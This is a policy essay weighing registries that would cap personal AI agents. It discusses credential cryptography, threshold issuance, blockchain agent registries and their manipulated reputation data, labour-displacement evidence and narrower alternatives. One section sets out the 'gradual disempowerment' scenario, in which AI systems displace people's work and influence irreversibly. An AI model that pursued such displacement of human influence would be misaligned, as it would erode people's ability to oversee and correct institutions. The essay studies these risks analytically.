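Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, supports zero-knowledge proofs but objects to systems that give each person exactly one identity. *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (Buterin, 2025) describes a design in which a secret on the user's phone generates a different ID for each application. Applications can't match their IDs with one another's, but each can limit a person to one account. Today, an ordinary person can fairly easily get about five Google accounts and use some of them under another name. People could therefore have less practical anonymity under such a system than they do now, even if the cryptography works perfectly.

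Buterin argues that a government or employer can order someone to reveal the secret and then see everything she has done with it. He adds that a fixed number of identities above one is also risky, because if everybody is known to have five, an official can demand all five. A cap of five agents per person creates the same situation.

Under the slot scheme, such a demand could reveal a lot, because anyone who obtained Ruth's *s* could recompute every tag she might have used. At three slots a day, that is 1,095 tags a year. If businesses had kept their lists of used tags, the official could search them for hers and recover her history of visits. Deleting the lists each night would prevent this, but Ruth couldn't verify that every business had done so.

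Buterin mentions a partial defence in which the user and the business compute each ID together. The user then can't prove which ID is hers without the business's help, so an official trying to identify it would need both of them to cooperate. But the business has to take part in every computation, and a government might well be able to compel it too.

He also lists errors that cryptography can't fix. Stateless people have no passport, dual citizens have two, and injuries can make a biometric scan fail. A hostile intelligence agency could print millions of false identities. These failures do the most harm when a single credential decides whether someone can take part. Under a complete registry, a person whose eyes the scanner couldn't read might have no agents, while someone with two passports had ten.

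Buterin would rather let people have several identities, with *N* identities ideally costing *N*² units. Few people would mind paying 4 units for two identities, but a thousand would cost a million. He reasons that a participant with ten times the resources has ten times the votes and also gains ten times as much from each, so the incentive to manipulate a system grows with the square of the participant's resources.

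Buterin thinks a mixture of identity providers would come close to this, since most people can get one more kind of ID with some effort and each further one is harder. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity* points to Human Passport, which already combines several weak signals, such as online accounts, into one score. Buterin warns that the benefits disappear if any single form of ID approaches a 100 per cent market share. A complete registry would be meant to reach that share by law.

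His alternative gives up a hard cap. Suppose a licence scheme charged *N*² dollars a year for *N* agents, and each agent earned a company $30,000 a year. The *N*th agent would add 2*N* − 1 dollars to the bill, so the company would keep buying until it had 15,000 agents. If the charge were 100*N*² dollars, it would stop at 150. A legislature could set the price to get roughly the number of agents it wanted, but that number would rise whenever agents became more profitable, which is when displacement would be worst. The scheme would also need some check on identity to stop the company from buying licences more cheaply through a hundred front companies.

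Buterin writes about identities for voting, social media and payments, where a few extra accounts do little harm. Someone who thinks each additional agent takes work from a person will find his alternative too loose. His objection still applies, because a strict limit per person requires somebody to know, or at least be able to prove, that a person has no other credential.

### Which assumptions each guarantee needs

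The security of these credentials depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, and nobody has proved the credentials unbreakable. The cap and Ruth's privacy depend on different problems. The guarantees in Camenisch and colleagues' scheme divide as follows, with differential privacy and chips added for comparison.

| Guarantee | What it depends on | What happens if that fails |
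|---|---|---|
| Published totals hide each person | Providers add the noise honestly, with no cryptographic assumption | Exact figures expose some people |
| Only the registrar can create slots | The strong RSA assumption | Forgers run agents beyond the cap |
| Tags don't reveal or link users | The y-DDHI or SDDHI assumption | Anyone with old tags may identify their owners |
| Using a slot twice reveals the cheat | Sound proofs, and businesses that pick a fresh R | Cheats stay anonymous |
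| A copied agent can't take its key along | A chip that resists tampering, and an honest manufacturer | Copies authenticate from anywhere |

The strong RSA assumption concerns a very large number N, the product of two secret primes. It assumes that, given a random value g, nobody without the primes can feasibly find an h and a whole number e above 1 such that h^e and g leave the same remainder when divided by N. The registrar knows the primes, so the assumption doesn't protect against the registrar itself. A dishonest registrar could create extra slots for the security services, and nobody could pick them out because tags are unlinkable. Sharing the power to issue credentials among several bodies would make this harder.

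The other two assumptions, y-DDHI and SDDHI, are slightly different versions of the claim that the tag formula's outputs can't be told apart from random values. Camenisch and colleagues prove that SDDHI holds against attackers who use only the group's basic operations and ignore how its elements are written down. Real attackers can use any structure they find, so the proof is good evidence but not a guarantee.

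A failure of privacy would be harder to repair than a failure of the cap. If someone learned to forge credentials, the registrar could end the problem by closing the scheme and enrolling people again, though this would be expensive. Enrolling people again would not protect old lists of tags, which would all become readable if someone learned to trace tags. A large enough quantum computer could both forge credentials and trace tags, since it could solve the mathematical problems behind RSA and the tag formula. Researchers are developing credentials meant to withstand quantum computers, but the new US post-quantum standards cover only ordinary signatures and the exchange of encryption keys, not anonymous credentials.

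A registrar planning a system to last for decades should assume that some of its cryptography will need replacing. It should be able to change schemes without asking 50 million people to enrol again in person, and it should require businesses to delete each day's tags as soon as the day ends.

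## Dividing the registrar's power or doing without a registrar

Anonymous credentials keep the registrar from tracking Ruth's agents, but somebody still has to issue the credentials and could refuse. A country could divide that power among several bodies, or let people register agents on a public blockchain that has no registrar.

A registrar issues credentials, stores records, links agents to names and revokes registrations. If one office does all of this, one corrupt manager may be able to abuse any of it. If a task is divided among several bodies, more people would have to collude to abuse it, but more also have to be available to perform it. Availability matters more for some tasks than for others. If too many bodies must approve each credential, an outage at one of them could leave Ruth without agents. Making an investigator wait an extra week for her name usually does little harm, so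 revealing it can require the consent of almost every body.

### Issuing credentials with three bodies out of five

*Coconut* (Sonnino, Al-Bassam and colleagues, 2018) describes how several authorities can jointly issue an anonymous credential. Suppose five bodies share the job in Ruth's country: the tax office, the election commission, the courts, a university and a consumer association. Ruth sends them her secret in encrypted form. Each body that approves her application returns a partial credential without learning the secret, and she needs any three of these to make a complete one.

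The method relies on a fact about curves. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Take the curve 7 + 2x + x², and let the signing key be its value at x = 0, which is 7. Three of the bodies hold the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 15 and 22. Fixed weights of 3, −3 and 1 recover the key:

(3 × 10) − (3 × 15) + (1 × 22) = 7

Someone who had only the 10 and the 15 could not work out the key. Coconut uses two such curves and much larger numbers. Ruth applies the weights to the partial credentials rather than to the keys, so nobody ever has to assemble the complete key. A single body that drew the curves would know the key, but the five can avoid this by generating their shares together.

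Three corrupt bodies could still create credentials beyond the cap, perhaps for the security services. Three could also shut Ruth out by refusing her, because the remaining two could not issue a credential on their own. Raising the threshold would make forgery harder, but fewer bodies would then be needed to shut someone out.

| Bodies that must approve | Corrupt bodies needed to forge a credential | Refusals or outages needed to stop one |
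|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If each body is offline 1 per cent of the time, at least three of the five will be offline together about 0.001 per cent of the time. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 1 in 860. Both figures assume that the bodies fail independently, which they won't if they share a software supplier or answer to the same minister.

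Duplicate enrolments are easier to arrange than forgeries. Any two groups of three bodies out of five have at least one member in common. If Ruth enrolled once with bodies 1, 2 and 3 and again with 3, 4 and 5, body 3 would see both applications. If body 3 were corrupt, it alone could let her enrol twice, unless the other bodies compared their lists.

The scheme is fast enough for everyday use. Sonnino and colleagues needed about 600 milliseconds to collect and combine partial credentials from ten authorities around the world, and about 10 milliseconds to check a credential. They designed it so that nobody can link two uses of a credential, even if all the authorities collude. In principle, Ruth's secret from the slot scheme could be one of the hidden values in such a credential.

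### Splitting the key to people's names

Investigators will sometimes have good reason to want the name behind an agent. In their paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request identity data that intermediaries hold. One answer is to encrypt every name and divide the key among five holders, four of whom must agree before anyone can read an entry.

Dividing the key differs from storing records in many places. Dutch towns and Korean websites each held complete records of some people, so a thief or an occupier needed only one town's or website's records to expose the people in them. With a divided key, a thief could steal three of the five shares and still learn nobody's name.

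Security experts have objected to stored access keys since the 1990s, when the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which it would have had a master key. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) that such systems would be risky and expensive whether one secure facility held the keys or several parties held shares of them. Whoever held the keys would have to keep them secret for years yet be able to use them at any hour, because the government wanted access within two hours and without the owner's knowledge.

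When British and American officials again asked for access to encrypted messages, many of the same experts responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper argued that the demand for fast access would make it impractical to split keys or keep them offline, the usual precautions for valuable keys. It also warned that a store of keys would attract attackers, and pointed out that Chinese agents had already hacked into Google's database of surveillance targets. A list of people whose agents the police had unmasked would attract attackers too.

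These objections concern keys to encrypted messages, and they apply less strongly to names if the law allows some delay. With a week to consider each request, the holders can keep their shares offline and notify Ruth afterwards. But if the police need names within two hours during an attack by a swarm of agents, the holders will probably automate their approval, and requiring four automatic approvals would protect Ruth little better than requiring one.

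Under any arrangement, the holders should never keep copies of the keys agents use to sign contracts, because a registrar with a copy could sign in Ruth's name. The 1997 report points out that nobody needs to recover a lost signing key, since the owner can cancel it and get another.

### Removals and public logs

A law could also require four of the five bodies to sign a revocation before businesses act on it. But credentials expire, so three bodies could still get rid of Ruth's agents by declining to renew her credential. Reid and colleagues explain that decentralised systems rely on expiry because they have no central provider in contact with every checking party, and so no reliable way to announce a revocation. They add that short-lived credentials are poorly suited to long-running agents. The law should therefore treat a refusal to renew as a revocation, requiring the same four signatures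 and giving the same right to a hearing.

Public logs can expose some abuses of these powers. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and under Certificate Transparency, the issuers record them in public logs that can only grow. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for agents' actions, explains that Certificate Transparency arranges entries in a Merkle tree. The log computes a short digital fingerprint of each entry, then one of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint remains. Changing any entry would change that final fingerprint. To prove that one entry is among 250 million, the log needs to supply only about 28 fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

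*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the idea to agents by logging when somebody creates, changes or revokes an identity. If businesses accepted only logged entries, a registrar could not secretly add 100,000 agents for the security services, because anyone could count them. It also could not remove a newspaper's agents without leaving a trace. It might show Ruth a log in which her entry was valid and her bank another in which it wasn't, but she and the bank would discover this if they compared the logs' final fingerprints.

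A log can't stop a registrar from doing the same things openly. It would show that Ruth's entry ended at 09:14 on Monday, but her gas payment would still fail that evening. Journalists might notice if revocations rose from 200 a day to 40,000, which could deter a government that fears embarrassment. The log is permanent, so its entries should contain numbers instead of names.

### Registrars that compete

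Another way to limit a registrar's power is to let people choose among several. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could certify agent identifiers, much as certificate authorities do for websites. Their model is Let's Encrypt, whose free, automatic certificates did much to spread encrypted connections on the web. If Ruth could move her agent's registration between registrars, as phone customers can keep their number when they switch carriers, no single registrar could shut her out, and a company that captured one registrar would not control the others.

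No widely trusted issuer of this kind exists for agents. Reid and colleagues think no single party has the standing or the funding to create one. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be able to, but no such body has taken on the job.

Let's Encrypt also has an easier task, because nobody limits how many websites a person can run. Under a cap of five agents per person, Ruth could register five with each of four registrars and run twenty. To prevent this, the registrars would need a shared list of everyone who had enrolled. The list could reveal much less than a full registry, since it would need only an encrypted mark for each person and nothing about their agents, but whoever controlled it could still shut Ruth out of all four registrars.

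Forgery would be easier than under the Coconut scheme, because if a bank trusts four separate registrars, a single careless or corrupt one could issue false credentials without help from the rest. Someone would also have to decide which registrars to trust. On the web, browser makers do this. For agents it might be the banks or a ministry, which would then have some of the power that competition was supposed to disperse.

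### An open registry on a blockchain

Blockchain registries go further by letting anyone register without approval. The best-known design, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), is a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It sets out three linked registries for agents that deal with strangers, and a version went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

The identity registry is a program on the blockchain. Anyone with a digital wallet can request an entry, and the program assigns the next free number and links that number to a file describing the agent, its services and perhaps a payment address. The owner can transfer the entry. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, calls the number a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier". No official can refuse Ruth an entry or take hers away, but a bank can still ignore it.

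In the reputation registry, clients rate agents and tag each rating with the quality being rated, such as reliability. The program stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still do so from another wallet. The validation registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the agent's work and loses a deposit if caught cheating.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every identity and reputation record on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. It found no validation registry operating on any of them.

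| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with neither payment proof nor a task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score across 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

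The researchers flagged reviewers by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it and grouping wallets with a common source. This method could overstate the shares, because a company may fund wallets for unrelated customers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and tags across long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Without the flagged feedback, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

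The scores are also fragile because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and the program hardly limits the value of a rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero.

Blockchain registries have grown quickly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that they held more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. But such totals are poor evidence of how many agents exist. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which covers 26 blockchains, finds that BNB Smart Chain has 62 per cent of the identities but only 2 per cent of the feedback. It also counts 29,172 identities on Ethereum, about 3,000 fewer than *AgentValve* does. Different dates or methods may explain the gap, but a government enforcing a cap would need a more reliable count.

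### Why an open registry cannot enforce a cap

A blockchain program could easily cap the registry at 250 million entries, but it could not stop one company from taking most of them. On Ethereum, the top 1 per cent of wallets already own 58.5 per cent of the registered agents, and a single transaction created 182 entries. This concentration is hard to interpret because a wallet with thousands of entries may belong to a distributor. One account on Base, linked to a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 entries and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses.

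A limit per person is harder still, because the program can tell wallets apart but not the people who own them. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that this problem extends well beyond blockchains. Without a trusted authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different party, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

Suppose a registry gave an identity to anyone who solved a computing puzzle. A company with 10,000 times the computing power of a person's phone could solve 10,000 puzzles while the phone solved one. If the puzzles came at different times, even the phone's owner could solve them one after another and collect as many identities as they liked. To limit each applicant to one identity, the registry would therefore have to test everyone at the same moment, on roughly equal machines.

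Vouching by existing members fails too. If any five members can admit a newcomer by vouching for them, five dishonest members can admit any number of invented people. Even honest members could be fooled unless they all tested newcomers at the same time. If 50 million members tested newcomers at different times, one applicant could, in theory, present a new name to each group of five and obtain 10 million identities.

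*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* therefore describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, and notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. Designs that seem to work without an authority often rely on an existing one, as a registry that accepts passport chips relies on the passport office.

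Zhang and colleagues try to make false identities harmless instead. In AgentValve, agents extend one another limited amounts of trust, and a payment goes through only along a path with enough trust to cover it. If honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to a fraudster's group, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time, whether the group contains four identities or 10,000. Even this design starts from a few participants whom everyone trusts. It could greatly reduce fraud, but it would not limit job displacement, because a company's 10,000 bookkeeping agents can replace human bookkeepers without any stranger trusting them.

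### Public records that nobody can delete

An open registry has one privacy advantage over live checks with a registrar. An airline that keeps its own copy of the blockchain can look up Ruth's agent without telling anybody. ERC-8004 also doesn't require her name.

But anyone can read what her agent does write to the blockchain. If it rates a clinic's agent and pays a law firm from the same wallet, her employer, a former partner or a foreign government could read both records years later. The later draft of the standard says that pointers and hashes on the blockchain "cannot be deleted", which it presents as protection for audits. Withdrawing a rating only marks it as withdrawn. A registrar, by contrast, could delete each day's tags at midnight.

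*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) already combines such records, linking entries to the services that agents offer and the feedback they have received. The funding traces that exposed suspicious reviewers would work equally well to connect Ruth's wallets if she opened a second one for medical matters and funded it from her first. Tracing is one of the few ways to catch people with many wallets on an open registry, so stricter enforcement would leave honest users with less privacy.

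### Whether a registry can be complete, private and free of a dominant authority

A registry can fairly easily have two of these three properties. A single enrolment office that issues anonymous credentials could make a registry complete and private, but that office would decide who gets in. An open registry with a new wallet for every task would be fairly private and have no dominant authority, but it couldn't be complete or enforce a cap. A public ledger on which everyone monitored everyone else might come closer to completeness without an authority, but it would severely reduce privacy, and people could still invent identities.

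Having three of five bodies issue jointly comes closest to achieving all three properties. Douceur's argument requires a "logically" central authority, meaning that the system as a whole must determine whether someone has already enrolled. Five bodies with a shared rule can do that without any one of them being in charge. They have to know who Ruth is when she enrols, but they don't have to learn what her agents do.

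The combination is therefore mathematically possible, but it may be politically impossible. A registry becomes complete only if a law makes banks, websites and cloud companies turn away unregistered agents, and the government and legislature that can impose such a law have power over all five bodies.

### When one government can compel every part

Dividing the registrar's power works best against people who act outside the law, such as a hacker, a bribed official or a minister who makes a quiet phone call. The minister would have to call three or four organisations, any of which might refuse or tell a newspaper. Division works much less well against a government that can lawfully order all of them to comply. A single Canadian emergency order in 2022 covered banks, insurers and payment companies. A similar order could require all five bodies to refuse the same people, or lower the number that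 must agree from four to one.

A country could put some of the bodies abroad. If three of the five were foreign, its government could not issue credentials or reveal names by giving orders only to the two at home. But Abelson and colleagues thought in 2015 that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to access schemes, partly because somebody has to decide which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part. Three foreign bodies could also stop a country's citizens from getting agents, which few governments would accept. A government could still bypass the foreign bodies by ordering domestic banks to refuse named customers.

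How much a government gains by compelling every body depends on what the bodies are able to do together:

| Power | Who must collude if the bodies are independent | What one government gets by compelling them all |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing credentials | Three of five | Extra agents for itself, and refusals for its critics |
| Opening names | Four of five | Every name in the registry |
| Revoking registrations | Four of five, or three that refuse to renew | Removals at will, though a public log would show them |
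| Tracing past uses of unlinkable credentials | Not possible for the issuers, even if all collude | Nothing from the issuers, though businesses may have their own records |

Dividing the key to people's names among several holders is weak protection against a future government, because the holders can always open the file together. The registry could leave out that key, but investigators would then have to find the people behind harmful agents through payments, internet addresses and the companies that run the agents. The power to refuse credentials is harder to leave out, because a cap works by refusing people.

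## Weighing surveillance against displacement

Giving anyone the power to refuse people agents makes sense only if it prevents something worse. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. As agents multiply, they displace people from work, income and influence.
2. That loss is grave and hard to reverse.
3. Limiting the number of agents would reduce it.
4. Only a complete registry can enforce a limit.
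5. The registry's own harms are smaller, or the country can contain them.

The argument needs all five, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Whether agents are displacing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI differs from earlier labour-saving machines. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI systems can increasingly do both, so displaced workers may find no harder job to move up to. Companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. The paper adds that expecting automation is itself damaging, because a firm that expects AI to do a job in five years has little reason to train a person for it now.

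American data show signs of this among young office workers. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million below its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, but it barely moved in the economy as a whole.

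The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose over the same period, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the starting year chosen for the trend line. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million for education and training, so the group has some reason to find that workers need help. But its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which have reason to play down the damage.

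Payroll records come closer to isolating the effect of AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other occupations, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, which should remove much of the effect of interest rates. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than just assisting people. These figures come from the November 2025 version, and the researchers revised the paper in August 2026. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per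 cent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Surveys of employers suggest a smaller effect. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a Census Bureau survey that asked firms, between November 2025 and February 2026, how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In total, 95.7 per cent of firms reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. About 18 per cent of firms were using AI at the time, so roughly three-quarters of the users must have seen no effect. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis dated October 14, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

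These findings are compatible. A firm that leaves two junior posts unfilled may well report no change, and a bad year for graduates in a few subjects would hardly show up in national totals. AI has probably begun to reduce openings for some young office workers, but there is little sign yet of general displacement.

None of this research counts agents, either. It measures how exposed an occupation is to AI, or whether a firm uses AI. An employer might hire fewer juniors because ten senior employees each use one chatbot, and a cap on agents would not change that.

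Kulveit and colleagues would not expect clear evidence yet. In their simplified model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is right, healthy wages today are little reassurance. The theory is also hard to test, because for years it would fit both rising and falling wages.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

People influence governments and markets by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence because they are needed. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we underrate this second influence because no society has ever been without it. If AI systems took over the work, elections and shops could carry on while institutions had less and less reason to serve people. People might grow richer but have less say or, in the severe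 version, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence "effectively irreversible", since people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, describe a faster route. They tentatively consider a society that includes digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have moral or political claims of their own. If anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, they argue, the society must either regulate the copying or give up one person, one vote. A basic income would have the same problem. If a country divides $500 billion a year equally among 50 million people, each gets $10,000. If a million digital minds also became entitled to equal shares and doubled in number every month, there would be over a billion after ten months, and each share would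 be about $466.

That arithmetic is a good reason to limit copying before giving agents votes or benefits, but a much weaker reason to limit it now, because a legislature can keep withholding both.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose their influence so smoothly. He mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people fighting back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Displaced professionals may be better at organising than the weavers were. Disempowerment also need not be global, because countries differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's protections for workers may help it cope with the disruption.

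Jedlička grants that events could still follow the gradual path for a long time, and that past societies' escapes don't guarantee another. His example of the machine-breakers also partly weakens his argument, because their direct impact was mostly short-lived. Still, he gives good reason to doubt that permanent disempowerment is the default.

Some smaller losses would be permanent anyway. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job in accounting may never become an accountant. If that happens to most aspiring accountants of that generation, the country will have few senior accountants in 2045, even if employers want them again by then.

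### Whether a cap would help

When a company replaces its bookkeeper with an agent, the company keeps the savings, while the bookkeeper and the shops where she spent her wages bear much of the cost. Companies will therefore add more agents than the public might choose. A cap on the number of agents could correct this and would also give displaced workers more time to retrain.

But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it. If only some countries adopt limits, the countries where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies. A firm in a country with limits could also send its bookkeeping to agents abroad.

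A cap also limits the number of agents but not how much work they do. If a country held its total at 250 million and each agent's output doubled every year, after three years they would do as much work as 2 billion of today's agents. A cap is also hardest to enforce on agents that do a company's internal work.

Not all agents displace people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests while keeping up with institutions run by AI. An equal cap would limit these delegates too. If Ruth's landlord, insurer and employer all negotiate through agents, her own agents help protect her influence.

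A cap might slow displacement for a few years in a country where most agents run on the systems of a few large providers, but it seems less likely to prevent displacement over decades.

### Whether only a complete registry can limit displacement

A cap on everybody's agents needs nearly complete registration. Bostrom and Shulman would go further. They think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run digital minds, including private computers. But they mainly want to protect digital minds from abuse and the public from dangerous AI, and neither aim has much to do with saving jobs.

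A legislature that wants to limit displacement has other options. It could tax revenue from AI and subsidise human work, or require a human decision in areas such as sentencing and dismissal. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, to spend some of the gains from AI on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A legislature could also limit agents only at large employers, which can replace the most people at once. These measures all need records about companies, but not a count of the agents that an individual such as Ruth has.

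### Whether the country can contain the registry's harms

Anonymous credentials and divided powers would keep much information from the registrar. Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard, an AI inspector that would get full access to a private computer, report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memory of everything else. Its code could be public, so that everyone could check what it looked for. Under a cap on the number of agents, it might count those on Ruth's computer, report that she was within the limit and forget what they were doing.

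This would expose less than ordinary monitoring, but Ruth would need proof that the inspector on her computer was running the published code. She would also depend on whoever wrote its instructions. An inspector that counted agents this year could use the same access to search for banned leaflets next year. The registrar could also still refuse her an agent, even if the inspector forgot what it saw.

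Two people who agree about how terrible displacement would be can still disagree about the registry, because they expect different results from the cap. To use invented percentages, suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of severe and lasting displacement, a cap would cut that to 18 per cent, and lasting repression would be equally bad. The registry then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of repression by more than 2 percentage points. Somebody who thinks the cap would halve the risk of displacement should accept an increase of up to 10 points.

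### How displacement makes a registry more dangerous

Displacement and repression could each make the other worse, though that calculation treats them as separate risks. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes from AI to states funded by oil. Such states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If the government supports displaced workers, it gains economic leverage over them. AI could also help the government predict protests and stop them early. Bostrom and Shulman similarly warn that better tools for coordination could reduce despots' need to accommodate anyone.

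Suppose Ruth loses her job and lives on a monthly payment that the government funds by taxing data centres. She can no longer go on strike, and she pays too little tax for the government to depend on it. She can still vote and protest, but by then most people use agents to find fellow protesters, book coaches and raise money. A registrar that could switch those agents off would hold back the resistance that Jedlička expects to save people from disempowerment.

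Much therefore depends on whether the cap works, and the registry would be most dangerous if the cap failed. If the cap works, most people keep their jobs, and a government that needs their work and taxes has a strong reason not to abuse the registry. The government has less reason for restraint if the cap fails and citizens are displaced, yet it can still use the registry to control them.

The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so needing people's labour is not the only reason a government listens to them. Courts, newspapers and political habits matter too, especially if they are strong before the oil money arrives.

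A serious counterargument is that leaving the number of agents unlimited also concentrates power, because whoever has the most computing power can run the most agents. Suppose a retailer runs a million agents and its employees' union runs 500, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. If the retailer uses its profits to run 50 per cent more agents each year while the union can afford no more, the ratio passes 15,000 to 1 in five years. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies compound such an advantage by using economic power to win favourable policies, which bring them more economic power. Governments with large data centres could increase their advantage over their citizens in the same way.

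This is a good argument for limiting the retailer. It does little to justify registering Ruth, whose handful of agents hardly affects the balance. A cap that bound her and her union but exempted the ministry and the retailer would make the imbalance worse.

### Narrower registries

Several narrower measures would address the largest operators while collecting much less about individuals.

| Measure | What it protects | What it gives up |
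|---|---|---|
| Register only companies and public bodies | Individuals' private dealings | Tracing and counting personal agents |
| Register only those above a threshold of computing power | Households and most small firms | Many small operators that add up to a large total |
| Collect totals from providers | Nearly everyone's privacy, and access to agents | Any power to stop a particular agent |
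| Add an expiry date to a complete registry | The chance to change course | Certainty for businesses, and little privacy while the law lasts |

The argument for exempting personal agents is that institutions have far more power than individuals, so the law should inspect institutions and protect individuals. A registrar could confirm that a bank's agent belongs to the bank. A personal agent might show a username and its model version, and the police would need a court order to learn more.

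The exemption would need careful drafting, because a firm with 10,000 employees could ask each of them to run 50 "personal" agents for work, leaving half a million agents uncounted. The exemption should therefore depend on whose work an agent does, not whose account it uses. Some agents would still be hard to classify, such as one that pays a freelance translator's gas bill and also invoices clients. Unions, churches and small parties probably need a separate exemption, because they are organisations too, and registering their agents would expose some of the activity that the personal exemption is meant to protect.

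A threshold based on computing power avoids some of these questions, because it applies regardless of what an agent is for. But it goes out of date quickly. If a threshold allows about 10,000 agents today and better software halves the computing power that each one needs, the same threshold will allow 20,000. It would also miss 100,000 small firms with 50 agents each, which together would run 5 million.

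Totals from providers, with noise added to hide individuals, could give labour researchers figures they lack, though they couldn't be used to enforce anything. If the number of agents in accounting tripled while junior hiring fell, and neither happened in nursing, the case for a limit would be stronger. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. A government could start collecting such figures next year without asking anyone to register.

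Expiry clauses follow from Bostrom and Shulman's warning against making too many permanent choices early. Jedlička explains how a choice can become permanent without anybody intending it. Organisations spend money on a system and build routines around it, so switching becomes expensive even if the system was never the best one. For example, the British parliament settled a dispute over railway track width in 1846, and that choice shaped later railways.

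If an agent registry ran for three years, every bank would have built registry checks into its software by the time the law lapsed. An expiry clause should therefore also end the duty to check the registry and require that its records be deleted. Renewal should require evidence that the cap has reduced displacement, since an expiry date does little if the legislature renews the law by habit.

A registry limited to large companies and public bodies seems the best of these options for addressing displacement, because employers decide whom to replace. It could use a threshold to exempt small firms and include an expiry date. It would be a poor tool for tracing a fraudster's personal agent, but that is not the purpose of a cap on agents.

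### Which mistake costs more

A government can build a complete registry that it didn't need, or go without one that would have prevented serious harm. Which mistake is worse depends on who would run the registry and who could correct the mistake afterwards.

In a country whose courts are strong and likely to stay so, going without a registry could do more harm than having one if displacement turned out to be severe and a cap worked. Judges can't give a generation the first jobs it missed, but they can restore Ruth's entry, order the registrar to delete records or strike down the whole law, although South Korea's real-name rule lasted five years before judges struck it down. Even so, a court could undo only part of the harm from an unnecessary registry, because it can't recall records that somebody has already copied. Waiting is also fairly safe at first, because a legislature that sees displacement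 growing can still act. It becomes a serious mistake if displacement grows faster than the country can pass a law and build a registry.

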